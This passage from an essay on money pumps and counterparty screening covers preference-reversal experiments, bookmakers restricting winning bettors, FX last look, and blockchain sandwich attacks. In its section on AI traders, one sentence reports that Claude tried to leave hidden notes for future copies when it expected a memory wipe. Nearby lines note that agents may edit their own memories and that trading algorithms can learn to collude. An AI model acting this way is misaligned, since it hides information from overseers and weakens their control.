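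The student explained the 550 points by saying that he had about one chance in three of winning. A third of 1,600 is 533, but this leaves out the points he would probably lose, which take about 104 off the average. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes the psychologists' theory that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. If that is what happened here, the student might only have to redo a sum to escape his cycle, whereas the professor would have to give up something she wants.

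### How many people an exploiter could pump

The student was far from unusual. Braga gives the results of the three experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971:

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary payoffs, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Imaginary payoffs, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
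| Real payoffs, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

With real payoffs, subjects could earn between 80 cents and $8. The psychologists later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people had answered carelessly because they had too little at stake. In their 1979 experiment, one group received a fixed $7 and another played or sold the bets for real money. When subjects chose the safer bet, their choice conflicted with their own prices for the bets 56% of the time in the fixed-pay group and 70% of the time in the real-money group. A Swiss team later raised average earnings to about 24 francs, and the rate of conflict fell to 45%, compared with 67% for the same bets in the American experiment. All these sums are too small to show what people would do with their savings.

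Grether and Plott also checked whether people quoted high prices out of a habit of haggling. The usual procedure gives them no reason to haggle. A subject names the lowest price she would accept for a bet, the experimenter draws an offer at random, and she sells if the offer is at least as high as her price. Naming a price above her true minimum can only lose her a sale she would have wanted. When Grether and Plott instead asked subjects what sum they would find exactly as good as the bet, they saw about as many reversals.

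These percentages still overstate how many people an exploiter could pump. The exploiter has to sell the victim one of the bets, but most of these subjects gave the prices at which they would sell, not buy. Suppose the student wouldn't part with A for less than 550 points but would pay only 390 for it. Lichtenstein would then sell A for 390 points, take it back in exchange for B, and have to pay 400 to buy B back, losing ten points overall. The pump makes money only if the victim will pay more for one bet than they would accept for the other.

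People tend to ask much more for a thing than they would pay for it. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) found that this gap faded as people traded repeatedly in a market, but preference reversals did not. Experience could therefore make people more vulnerable to money pumps, because it removes a reluctance to buy that had protected them and leaves the preference reversals in place.

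The percentages may also include people who have a consistent ranking and sometimes make a slip. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, apply a test for this. Suppose that a share *q* of people really prefer the safer bet, and that people slip at one fixed rate when they choose and at another when they set prices. Let *a* be the share of answers that favour the safer bet both times and *d* the share that favour the riskier one both times, while *b* and *c* are the shares of the two kinds of reversal. If slips explain everything, then

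*q*(1 − *q*) = (*ad* − *bc*)/((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

For the first experiment of 1971, the right-hand side is 0.29. But *q*(1 − *q*) can't exceed 0.25, so slips alone can't explain those answers.

Random slips can account for the results of most experiments in which subjects played for money. Berg and his colleagues pooled 3,185 observations from such experiments and found a reversal rate of 36%. In a model of such slips, these figures imply that about 24% of people preferred the safer bet, and that people slipped in a third of their choices and nearly a tenth of their prices. Someone whose reversals are random slips has no cycle of preferences for an exploiter to learn. The exploiter could still profit by repeating an offer until the person slipped, and with a slip rate of one third, would have about a 70% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

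### Trades that subjects couldn't refuse

In most of these experiments, subjects lose nothing by being inconsistent. The experimenter usually picks one of a subject's decisions at random and carries out only that one, so the subject never completes a cycle of trades.

Some experimenters have run money pumps on people. An early study was *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). According to Braga, it concentrated on the total number of inconsistencies, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic stressed that one kind of reversal was much more common than the other. The total is the better measure of exposure to an exploiter, who can make money from either kind. If someone chooses the riskier bet but prices the safer one higher, the exploiter starts by selling them the safer one.

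In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put subjects who gave conflicting answers through cycles of trades that cost them money. Loomes and his colleagues report that these subjects quickly learned to give answers that couldn't be exploited, and kept doing so with bets they hadn't seen before.

Chu and Chu's subjects do seem to have learned, but the experiment provides little evidence about counterparty screening because they couldn't refuse to trade. The experimenter held them to their stated choices and prices, so they could only defend themselves by stating different ones. There were also no honest traders whose business they would have lost by refusing, and they didn't need to work out who was exploiting them. The experiment shows that people will change their answers when they have no other defence, but not that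 they would prefer this to refusing to trade.

A new answer also doesn't prove that a preference has changed. Someone who feels exactly as the student did could say 399 for A simply to stop the losses. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) provides better evidence. It combined market discipline with questions that had no money at stake. Subjects stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the prices they stated. The improvement extended to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could pump them and they had nothing to gain by disguising an inconsistency. They may have come to value the bets differently, or they may have carried over a habit of giving cautious answers.

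In a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren taught subjects about money pumps through hypothetical examples, without the losses. Loomes and his colleagues say the effects were similar. An agent may therefore be able to learn from a description of the pump, without first losing money to one. The student had heard such a description and still hadn't settled on a change by the end of his interview, but he was only one person, and Lichtenstein had spent much of the time arguing with him.

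People who had been through a real or hypothetical pump also tended to put lower values on other lotteries with a small chance of winning. This helps anyone who had been overpricing those lotteries. But someone whose prices were already right would now sell too cheaply to honest buyers, a loss similar to that from turning honest traders away. Learning from a pump can therefore make some people's pricing worse.

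Loomes and his colleagues doubt that these experiments explain much about everyday life, where people meet obvious money pumps only in confidence tricks. They think a simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, probably protects people from those tricks more than consistent preferences do. Such a rule is a crude form of counterparty screening. If they are right, people already rely on the defence that the pump experiments prevented them from using. They offer this explanation as a plausible guess and didn't test it.

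### What ordinary trading teaches

If money pumps are rare, perhaps people lose their cyclic preferences through ordinary buying and selling instead. Loomes and his colleagues describe the most credible way this could happen, which they call market discipline, where people correct a mistake after losing something by it.

Mispricing a bet often does a trader no harm. Suppose bet A is really worth 385 points to her, but she asks 550 for it. If the market price is 300, she keeps the bet, and if it is 600, she sells. Both decisions are correct. She has reason to regret her mistake only if the price is between 385 and 550, because she then keeps a bet she should have sold. A trader can therefore overprice a bet for a long time without finding out.

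Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that after five rounds of an auction, the prices people asked generally agreed with their choices. In Harold Lindman's 1971 experiment, prices also moved closer to choices by the sixth time people did it. In the Swiss experiment, by contrast, a second run reduced reversals only slightly, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

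The auction result has another explanation. In a second-price selling auction, the seller who asks the least makes the sale and receives the second-lowest asking price, which is below what most sellers ask. If people are unsure what a bet is worth and take the last price as a hint, they will ask less next time. They are likely to be least sure about the riskier bet, because its large prize makes a wide range of prices seem reasonable. Its price therefore falls furthest, and reversals become rarer even if nobody has learned from a mistake. Loomes and his colleagues call this shaping and note that prices in Cox and Grether's auctions did follow earlier market prices. When they designed their own experiment to account for shaping, the reversals persisted.

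Even professional traders can keep an inconsistency for years. Loomes and his colleagues cite John List's study of sports card dealers, who showed the "more is less" effect, in which people value a bundle less than part of it. Their customers presumably come to buy cards rather than to look for gaps in the dealers' reasoning.

Information about the bets may reduce preference reversals more than experience of the market does. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) let people watch the lotteries played before making decisions, and this removed the reversals. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz found that playing out the bets made people's answers more coherent even when nobody received any money. Many of these cycles may therefore come from not knowing what a bet is like. People with such cycles would do better to learn more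 about what they are buying, and don't need to identify exploiters. This doesn't help the professor, who already knows what is in her contracts.

### Bidding for a company

Subjects in money-pump experiments can see that they have lost money, but the victims of an informed trader often can't, which makes it harder for them to learn when to refuse. In the takeover game, a subject bids for a company whose owner knows its value. The company is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to its owner, and it is worth 50% more to the bidder. The owner accepts any bid at least as high as the company's value to him.

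A bid of 60 loses money on average, even though the average company is worth 75 to the bidder. As with Akerlof's used cars, only the owners of the worse companies will sell at that price. Those companies are worth 45 on average to the bidder, so she loses an average of 15 when an owner accepts. A bid of *b* loses *b*/4 on average when accepted, and the owner accepts with probability *b*/100. The expected loss from making the bid is therefore *b*²/400, which is 9 for a bid of 60. The best bid is zero, which amounts to refusing to deal. The bidder doesn't need to screen owners, because every owner in the game is an informed trader.

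Many people bid anyway, and the results of their bids can easily mislead them. These are the results of a bid of 60:

| Company's value to its owner | Chance | What happens | Average result for the bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 40% | The owner sells and the bidder loses | −30 |
| 40 to 60 | 20% | The owner sells and the bidder gains | +15 |
| 60 to 100 | 40% | The owner refuses | 0 |

On average, one purchase in three makes a profit at any bid up to 100. After three purchases, a bidder has about a 70% chance of having made a profit at least once, and she may blame her losses on bad luck. To tell bad luck from a bad policy, she could compare her average loss with its standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance. Her expected average loss doesn't reach twice the standard error until she has bought about twelve companies, which takes around twenty rounds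 if she bids 60 each time.

The student lost 149 points in Lichtenstein's cycle of trades and would have lost another 149 if he had repeated it on the same terms. The loss involved no chance, so one cycle was enough to show him what was happening. Losses to better-informed traders do depend partly on chance, so it is risky to assume that people who learn quickly from a money pump will also learn to refuse such traders.

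The game also shows when the bidder would profit from telling owners apart. If some owners know no more than she does, they expect their company to be worth 50 to them and always accept 60, so she gains 15 on average. With an informed owner she loses an average of 9 per bid, counting the bids he refuses. Bidding 60 to everyone is therefore profitable as long as fewer than 62.5% of owners are informed. Above that share she should stop bidding unless she can tell the two kinds of owner apart. If she can, she can keep trading with the uninformed ones, however few they are.

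### Language models as traders

Direct tests of money pumps on language models are hard to find, as are tests of whether a model will ask why someone has made it an offer, or refuse to trade because of the answer. Researchers have more often studied whether models choose consistently and how well they bargain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, September 2025) surveyed this work and noted that there were few ways to measure how AI agents perform when they deal with one another.

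Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models behaved much as expected utility theory predicts, including in choices that involve risk or delay. Models that behave this way would be hard to exploit with a money pump. But other researchers dispute that the models have stable preferences at all, and Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence to decide.

Both findings could be correct. The student chose consistently between the bets, picking B all three times, and he consistently priced A above B. The cycle appeared only when Lichtenstein combined the student's choices and prices. A language model could likewise pass a test that includes only choices and still have a cycle that an exploiter could use by mixing choices with prices. A test for cycles therefore needs to measure the same preferences in more than one way.

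Models have also had trouble with simpler economic reasoning. Hadfield and Koh report that GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in one 2024 evaluation, scored only 33% better than guessing on problems of strategy and expected utility. In a 2025 evaluation that left out strategy, almost all the models did barely better than guessing when maximising a profit. An agent with this weakness could lose money to anyone, even if its preferences were consistent. But newer models have replaced GPT-4 Turbo, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

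The evidence on bargaining is also mixed. In experiments by Deng and colleagues (2024), language models bargained skilfully and roughly as economic theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found what Hadfield and Koh call "large disparities" in how good a deal different AI agents could get.

An agent can get a poor deal without being money-pumped. Suppose it pays $20 for a swap worth $25 to its owner, when a better negotiator would have paid $5. The owner gains $15 less than she could have, but she is still $5 better off than without the trade. Refusing to deal with stronger negotiators would lose her that $5, so it makes sense only if the agent can get a better price from somebody else. A money pump leaves the owner with less than she had before, so an experiment that reports only who got the better deal can't show whether anyone needed protection.

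A test of screening would have to give the agent something to lose by refusing. It could mix a few exploiters among many honest traders, have them all open with the same offer, and let the agent leave at any time. The experimenter would count both the money exploiters took and the honest trades the agent turned down. The test would also distinguish screening from repair, because only an agent that screens would treat the two kinds of trader differently.

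### Learning whom to refuse

An AI agent might learn from its own results to avoid exploiters, but experiments with trading algorithms suggest that it could also learn to collude. Some of these algorithms learn by reinforcement, trying different actions and repeating the profitable ones. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep their prices above the competitive level. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that algorithms trading a financial asset can learn to collude even when they can't observe one another's trades directly.

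This happens partly because the algorithms stop trying some actions too soon. An algorithm that trades aggressively may lose money by chance and never trade that way again. Once all of them have done this, they all trade cautiously and none learns that it could do better. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found that prices move towards the competitive level if the algorithms have to keep experimenting. This gives the professor a reason not to rely on competition between deans if the deans are software, because they may never learn to undercut each other.

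An agent that learns from its trades whom to refuse could keep refusing honest traders by mistake. If it wrongly trusts an exploiter, its losses let it correct the mistake, but once it refuses an honest trader, it gets no more results to show that it was wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that trades with an honest trader are profitable on average but one in four loses money by chance. An agent that drops a trader after a single loss will drop about three-quarters of honest traders within five trades. To avoid this, it would sometimes have to trade again with traders it suspects and risk losing more money to a real exploiter.

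The agent could instead try to infer what a trader wants from his behaviour. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, survey methods for predicting an opponent's goals and actions. They point out that these methods often rely on restrictive assumptions, which require some prior knowledge of the opponent. An exploiter has reason to hide that information from the agent. Research on how to respond to other agents has also concentrated on adversaries and human opponents, and they consider it unclear how well the methods would work where both sides could gain by cooperating. A method developed against opponents who always want to win might misclassify cooperative traders as exploiters.

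AI agents may have evidence about each other that people lack, because they could read each other's source code before agreeing to trade. Hadfield and Koh discuss this as a way for agents to make commitments that people can't. In theory, two programs that can read each other can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A screening agent could use the same access to check whether a trader's program was built to lead it through a cycle of trades. But an exploiter who could read the agent's code in return might learn its preferences, the most it would pay, and its rule for refusing, without having to make test offers. Reading the code of systems built on language models might also reveal little about what they would do, because even their developers don't fully understand why they behave as they do.

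An agent with no memory of past conversations can't recognise a returning offer unless it can consult a record of its earlier trades. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might also influence their own memories, by choosing not to record something or by leaving messages for their later selves. During safety testing, Anthropic's model Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself when it expected its memory to be wiped. A trading record is therefore safer if the owner keeps it and the agent can't edit it.

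An owner may also be able to make her agent firmer than she is. Gustafsson's objection to resolute refusal needn't apply to software that negotiates for her, because she can give it different preferences from hers, including a preference for refusing. When it refuses, it is then acting on its own preferences, and she keeps her money. Hadfield and Koh trace the general idea to Thomas Schelling, who saw in 1960 that people can gain by delegating their bargaining to someone with different incentives. They add that it is easier to choose the preferences of an AI agent than those of a human one. But they warn that if each owner tries to make her agent harder to please than the others, the agents may fail to agree on trades that all their owners wanted.

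## How bookmakers and dealers screen their customers

Bookmakers and currency dealers decide every day whom to trade with and on what terms. They can identify most of their customers, they keep records of past trades, and in many places the law lets them turn away anyone likely to cost them money. The customers they worry about know something about a football match or an exchange rate, and don't know, or need to know, anything odd about the bookmaker's or dealer's preferences.

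### Beating the odds without knowing football

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, made money from football betting without trying to predict matches. They compared the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and looked for one offering higher odds than the rest. Odds of 2 pay $2 for each $1 staked, including the stake, so they are fair if the result has a 50% chance. They converted the average odds for a result to a probability and subtracted five percentage points, mostly to allow for the bookmakers' commission. They bet if any bookmaker's odds were still fair or better at this lower probability.

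Suppose the average odds on a home win are 2, which implies a 50% chance. The rule lowers this to 45%, so the team would bet at any odds above 2.22. From past results, they estimated that home wins with average odds of 2 happen about 46.6% of the time. A bet at odds of 2.25 would earn about five cents per dollar on average.

On ten years of past odds, the rule picked 56,435 bets and returned 3.5%. The team then placed 265 real bets and made $957.50, which they call a return of 8.5%, though on flat stakes of $50 it comes to about 7%. Their real bets and earlier practice bets made $2,086 together, and someone betting at random would have done at least as well about one time in eleven.

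Within a few months, bookmakers were cutting the team's stakes, in one case to $1.25, or refusing its bets, and the team gave up. It had broken no rules and had used only published prices.

The bookmakers can't have learned much from the team's winnings, so they were probably looking at something else. At odds of about 2.3, a bettor who really earns 7% needs roughly 1,100 bets before her average profit reaches twice its standard error. This team had placed 265, spread over several firms.

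### The closing line

Bookmakers most likely spot informed customers by comparing the odds they took with the closing line, the last odds on offer before a match starts. By then, the odds reflect late news and most of the informed bettors' money. Someone who took odds of 2.30 on a team that closes at 2.10 got a good price, whether or not the team wins. A bookmaker can make this comparison for every bet, and because the result of the match doesn't affect it, a pattern shows up much sooner than it would in profits.

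The Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked licensed bookmakers for each customer's record against the closing line and her stake factor, which sets her maximum bet as a share of the normal one. A staff memo in the commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have a lowered limit, and those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. The analysis didn't consider other possible reasons for a limit.

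Britain's Gambling Commission collected similar figures for 2024 from some of the largest online bookmakers. Its chief executive published them in a blog post, Rhodes (2025), *Commercial restrictions by betting operators*.

| | Britain | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with reduced stakes | 2.68% | 0.64% |
| Of these, cut to less than 1% of the normal maximum | 22.4% | 12.7% |
| Cut to between 1% and 49% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
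| Cut to 50% or more | 13.5% | 17.7% |

Some British bookmakers counted accounts twice, which is why that column adds up to slightly more than 100%. British bookmakers also closed 2.23% of accounts for commercial reasons. They had restricted 643,779 of 14.9 million accounts (4.31%) in some way.

These percentages understate how often bookmakers restrict serious bettors. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* describes a survey of the newspaper's readers in which 31.8% of respondents said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the respondents also bet more than most people and often hold several accounts.

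Among the restricted British accounts, 46.8% were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.4% of all active accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones, though both numbers are rough because two firms had trouble supplying the data. Just over half of the restricted accounts had lost money. Some of them may belong to skilled bettors who had been unlucky, and a bookmaker watching the closing line would notice their skill despite their losses. Others were presumably restricted by mistake.

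Bookmakers don't seem to correct many of those mistakes. When the Massachusetts regulator checked again six months later, most customers' stake factors were the same, even where their record against the closing line had changed substantially. The bookmakers were still taking small bets from most limited customers, so they had new evidence but apparently made little use of it. A bookmaker has so many customers that it loses very little by misjudging one.

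British bookmakers may legally turn away a customer for winning, because they have no duty to serve everybody. But parts of Australia have a minimum-bet rule, which requires a bookmaker to accept bets up to a certain size from anyone.

### Betting through a friend

A restricted bettor can ask a friend to open an account and place the bets for her. The bookmaker sees a new customer with no history and applies a normal limit. Checking identities doesn't help much, since the friend is a real person with real documents. Friedman and Resnick admitted the same weakness in their scheme for giving each person a single name.

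A bettor who has been limited can use a friend's account, but only until that account develops a record of its own. If the bookmaker needs fifty bets to spot the pattern, then at $50 a bet and a 7% return, the account earns about $175 before he limits it. The bettor loses money if the friend charges more than that. The bookmaker doesn't have to find out who is behind the account, because he can recognise the pattern from the bets alone.

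Bookmakers can also treat several accounts as one. A Fanatics house rule, which the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2024) reproduces, lets the bookmaker apply a single maximum payout to customers it believes are acting together to get round its payout limits. Rhodes worries that restrictions encourage people to use multiple accounts, which weakens controls against crime and match-fixing.

Since 1 June 2026, bookmakers in Massachusetts have had to tell customers within 48 hours that they have limited an account. According to Gaming Intelligence, a trade publication, they must give each customer a specific reason. Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits* quotes a FanDuel notice that gives "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing" as the reason. Several bettors reported that bookmakers had closed their accounts instead, which the rule doesn't cover. The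 notices are fairer to customers, but skilled bettors can also learn from them what to disguise.

### Last look

Currency dealers often screen the trade instead of the customer. A dealer streams prices to many clients at once, and the market may move before a client's request reaches him. Under a practice called last look, he can see the request and then reject it. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) describes the procedure, here with invented prices:

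1. The dealer offers euros at $1.1000.
2. A client asks to buy at that price.
3. The dealer checks the details of the request and the client's credit.
4. He compares his quote with the current price. If euros now cost $1.1003 and he tolerates a difference of only $0.0002, he rejects the trade.
5. The client learns that she has no euros, and she may have to pay more for them elsewhere.

If the price had fallen to $1.0997 instead, a dealer with a symmetric rule would also have rejected the trade, although it would have made him money, while a dealer with an asymmetric rule would have accepted it. Dealers use both kinds of rule, and the committee that maintains the industry's code of conduct asks them to disclose which.

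Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton (2018), in *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look*, point out that last look targets a strategy rather than a type of trader. The dealer can't tell whether a client is deliberately trading on an out-of-date price, and a big investor may do so with some orders and not others. The dealer therefore also rejects trades from ordinary clients whose timing was lucky. New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $150 million in 2015 over its use of last look. According to the magazine *CFO*, the bank had defended last look as protection against traders with faster technology, but the regulator found that it had used the system "broadly and indiscriminately".

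In a model by Cartea and colleagues, brokers break even. If there is only one place to trade, last look reduces brokers' losses to fast traders, so the spread narrows. Ordinary clients pay less per trade but lose some of their most profitable trades, so they can end up better or worse off.

When only one of two venues allows last look, the result depends on where the fast traders start. If few of them use the last-look venue, everyone eventually moves there and the other venue closes. If many do, they leave for the other venue, where spreads then widen, and some ordinary clients move to the last-look venue. Both venues can survive, and the one with last look doesn't always have the narrower spread.

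Real prices provide less support for the claim that last look tightens prices. One respondent to the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *GFXC Last Look Request for feedback* found only circumstantial evidence for it. JP Morgan told the trade journalist Colin Lambert that it adds no waiting time and still quotes competitive spreads, but the bank has an interest in saying so.

Lambert (2025), in *The Last Look…*, reports that three clients who each used only a few dealers, and had good relationships with them, saw 3–4% of their requests rejected, up from 1–2% some months earlier. On several platforms with many dealers, the rate was 10–25%. Lambert (2021), in *A Glimpse Inside the Strange World of Last Look*, followed one client's trades with 25 dealers for a month. The dealers took an average of 49 milliseconds to accept a trade and 169 to reject one. One dealer accepted in about 21 milliseconds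 but took almost 2.4 seconds to reject, which gave it plenty of time to see where the price was going.

Barzykin (2026) writes in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* that institutional dealers now decide whether to accept a trade as soon as the request arrives. He works at HSBC, but his paper presents a model, not a study of the bank's trades. For one liquid currency pair, he calculates that a dealer has no reason to reject any trade if requests arrive within a tenth of a second of the quote, because a slightly wider spread covers the losses. With longer delays, the dealer starts to reject trades and narrows the spread.

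Barzykin also allows for clients who send fewer requests after a rejection. His dealer therefore accepts some trades that he knows will lose money, because refusing them would cost him more in future business. The simple rule for accepting an offer assumed that refusal was free. If refusing costs *r*, the limit on the chance that a trader is a bad one rises from *g*/(*g* + *L*) to

(*g* + *r*)/(*g* + *L*).

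Suppose an honest trade gains 1 (*g*) and a bad one loses 20 (*L*). If refusing loses nothing, a trade is worth accepting only when the chance that it is bad is below 4.8%. If refusing loses 1, that limit doubles to 9.5%. A professor who has to keep working with the dean should therefore accept more suspicious offers from him than one who will never see him again.

### Paying for uninformed customers

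Share dealers can attract good customers instead of turning away bad ones. A dealer may pay a broker to send him small investors' orders rather than send them to the main exchange. He fills the orders himself and keeps the spread. He is willing to pay because small investors rarely know anything that he doesn't.

A firm that buys orders can screen customers simply by checking which group they belong to, without a history of each one. Battalio and Holden (2001) cite a 1991 report by a committee of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which confirmed that such firms routinely excluded the orders of professional traders.

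When a dealer pays brokers for small investors' orders, the exchange may be left with the better-informed customers and have to charge everyone else more. In the market where a good is worth either 0 or 100, suppose that 20 of 100 traders are informed, so dealers sell at 60. Another dealer then pays brokers for the orders of 40 uninformed small investors. Of the 60 traders who remain, 20 are informed, and the selling price on the exchange rises to about 67.

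Small investors may not gain either. If the dealer who bought their orders matches the exchange's price, they also pay 67 for something worth 50 on average, and the dealer has 17 to share with their brokers. The investors gain only if they get back more than 7 of that 17 through better prices or lower commissions.

Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara (1996), in *Cream-Skimming or Profit-Sharing?*, tested whether the orders differ. They used a statistical model of how trades arrive to estimate how much information orders carried in New York and Cincinnati, for stocks known to be part of such arrangements and traded in both places. The information in the orders differed significantly between the two exchanges, in a way consistent with somebody skimming off the uninformed orders.

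This supports the first step of the argument, that the two places had different customers, but it doesn't establish that anyone in New York paid more as a result. Comparing average trading costs in the two places wouldn't settle the question, because a dealer with less informed customers can charge less even if he is no more efficient. A better test would measure how the spread on the main exchange changes as uninformed orders leave it, controlling for other changes at the time.

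### Scoring each trade

A broker who knows her clients can estimate how likely each new trade is to cost her money. In *Detecting Toxic Flow*, Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023) tried this on 462,023 euro-dollar trades that six clients made with one broker in 2022. They call a trade toxic if the client could have reversed it at a profit within a set time.

By this definition, 25.5% of trades were toxic within five seconds, 58.4% within thirty and 71% within seventy. Most of that increase doesn't require clients to be better informed. A price that moves at random will eventually move far enough to cover the spread, so almost every trade becomes toxic if given enough time, and a broker who assumed that every client with a toxic trade was informed would be wrong about most of them.

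The running share of a client's past trades that had turned toxic predicted whether her next trade would do so about as well as a coin toss. That isn't surprising, since the six clients' thirty-second toxicity rates all lay between 50% and 63%. The method might work better for a broker with more varied clients.

A neural network did much better by using the state of the market at the time of each trade, along with the client's recent activity and holdings. Its predictions became substantially worse without the information about the client, so identity was useful, but mainly in combination with the other inputs.

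Instead of refusing a trade that looks toxic, the broker can accept it and immediately pass on the risk by making the same trade in the open market. The rule for accepting an offer gives a rough idea of when to do this. A toxic trade typically cost her $7 per €100,000 and any other typically earned her $8, so she should keep a trade if its chance of being toxic is below 8/15, or about 53%. At thirty seconds, the average trade's chance of being toxic is above that limit, so a broker who knew only the average would pass on the risk of every trade. Good predictions would let her keep the safe ones.

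In the simulation, the network made more money than the simpler methods. But Cartea and colleagues chose each method's best cut-off after seeing the results, which overstates how well all of them perform, and they ignored the effect that passing trades on would have on market prices. They also mention that a broker may want to keep a client who always wins, because the broker may learn from her trades which way prices are about to move, and that can be worth more than the broker loses to her.

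### What the professor lacks

Bookmakers, dealers and brokers can all find out whether a customer knew something by checking the trade against a later price, such as the closing odds or the exchange rate thirty seconds on. The professor has no such price. A last look at every swap wouldn't help her, because nothing about the contracts would have changed.

She also sees far fewer trades than the broker, which had hundreds of thousands to learn from. A bookmaker who misjudges one customer has millions of others. A program that trades for many owners might collect enough data to score its counterparties, but it would still need a definition of a bad trade, since each trade gives its owner something they prefer to what they gave up.

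In these markets, someone in the professor's position is more likely to be the customer. A firm that can identify winning customers can also identify losing ones, and Massachusetts bookmakers treat the two groups differently. Customers with raised limits were far more likely to have VIP status, which can include a personal host and special offers, while very few limited customers had it. A customer can use her own treatment as evidence, since a bookmaker who invites her to bet more probably expects her to lose, although he may simply have noticed that she bets a lot.

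## Automated arbitrage and the screening of AI agents

Bookmakers can turn customers away because they know who holds each account. Exchanges that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, don't need accounts. They identify traders only by address, and anyone can create as many addresses as they like. Much of the trading comes from arbitrage agents, which are programs that find and make trades that profit their owners because others have mispriced something or chosen inconsistently. The ledger is public, so researchers can count the attacks and estimate how much money they make.

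### An order that gives away its limit

On many blockchain exchanges, people trade with a pool of two assets instead of a dealer, and a formula sets the price. In a constant-product pool, the two quantities multiplied together must stay the same after every trade. If a pool holds one million dollars and one million tokens and charges no fees, a buyer who pays in $10,000 receives about 9,901 tokens, and the next buyer faces a higher price.

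Her order usually waits in a public queue before it goes through. The price may move in the meantime, so the order states the smallest number of tokens she will accept. If she tolerates 1% less than she expected, anyone who reads the queue can see that she would accept about 9,802. In a sandwich attack, a bot can buy just ahead of her with about $5,063, raising the price until she gets exactly that minimum. Her purchase pushes the price up further, and the bot sells its tokens right afterwards for a profit of about $101. A pool fee of 0.3% per trade would reduce the profit by about $30, but she could still lose up to about $100 on a $10,000 order with a 1% tolerance.

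The dean had to find out what the professor would pay for each swap, but this buyer publishes her limit. The bot doesn't need her preferences to be cyclic. It also doesn't need to know what the token is worth, which makes it an exploiter rather than an informed trader. But she can't refuse to deal with it, because she trades only with the pool and the bot never makes her an offer.

She can set a tighter limit of 0.1%, which exposes only about $10, but her order then fails whenever the price moves against her by more than 0.1% while she waits. The professor had the same problem when she considered paying no more than $1 for a swap.

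*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a real case on the Ethereum blockchain. On 10 May 2025, a bot bought about 319 million units of the token RATO for 1.587 ETH, Ethereum's own currency. A trader then paid 0.83 ETH for 157 million RATO, and the bot sold its holding for 1.642 ETH, making roughly $130 before network fees. The paper puts the trader's shortfall at almost 10 million RATO, but it assumes that without the bot he would have paid the bot's average price. His order was smaller and would have moved the price less. A calculation from the three trades, with a pool fee of 0.3%, gives about 170 million RATO as the amount he would have received, so he lost nearly 13 million, or 7.6%.

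*Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, drew attention to bots that jump the queue on these exchanges and modelled how they outbid one another in fees for an earlier place. Sandwich attacks became prominent on Ethereum around 2020 and averaged more than 4,400 a day from October 2022 to September 2024.

### What the owners of a pool lose

People who supply a pool's assets in return for its fees also lose money to arbitrage agents, but in their case the agents are informed traders. Suppose a pool holds 500,000 tokens and $500,000, pricing each token at $1, and the price elsewhere jumps to $1.05. The pool still sells tokens starting at $1, so an arbitrage agent buys about 12,050 of them, until the pool's price reaches $1.05. The agent pays about $12,348 for tokens now worth about $12,652, gaining about $305.

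For a small price change of *r*, the agent's gain is about *r*²/8 of the pool's value. Over many small changes, this gives an expected loss per day of

*σ*²/8

of the pool's value, where *σ* is the daily volatility, or the standard deviation of the day's price change. At a volatility of 5%, the owners lose about 0.03% a day, which is $312 on a pool worth a million dollars and about 11% over a year. To earn that back at a fee of 0.3%, the pool needs around $104,000 of trade a day.

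The formula comes from *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022), by Jason Milionis and colleagues. They compare the pool with a trader who makes the same changes to his holdings at market prices. Comparing it with someone who kept the original tokens would mix this loss with gains or losses from changes in market prices.

If the price falls back to $1, another arbitrage agent sells the pool about 12,050 tokens and leaves it with exactly what it had at the start. The two agents have made about $600 between them. The owners have missed a profit that a dealer with up-to-date prices would have made. This resembles a lap of a money pump, except that the owners, unlike the professor, haven't paid for something they already had. A pool that anyone can use can't refuse a particular trader, so the owners protect themselves as the dealer does, by charging everyone a fee.

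### Dutch books with no inconsistent bettor

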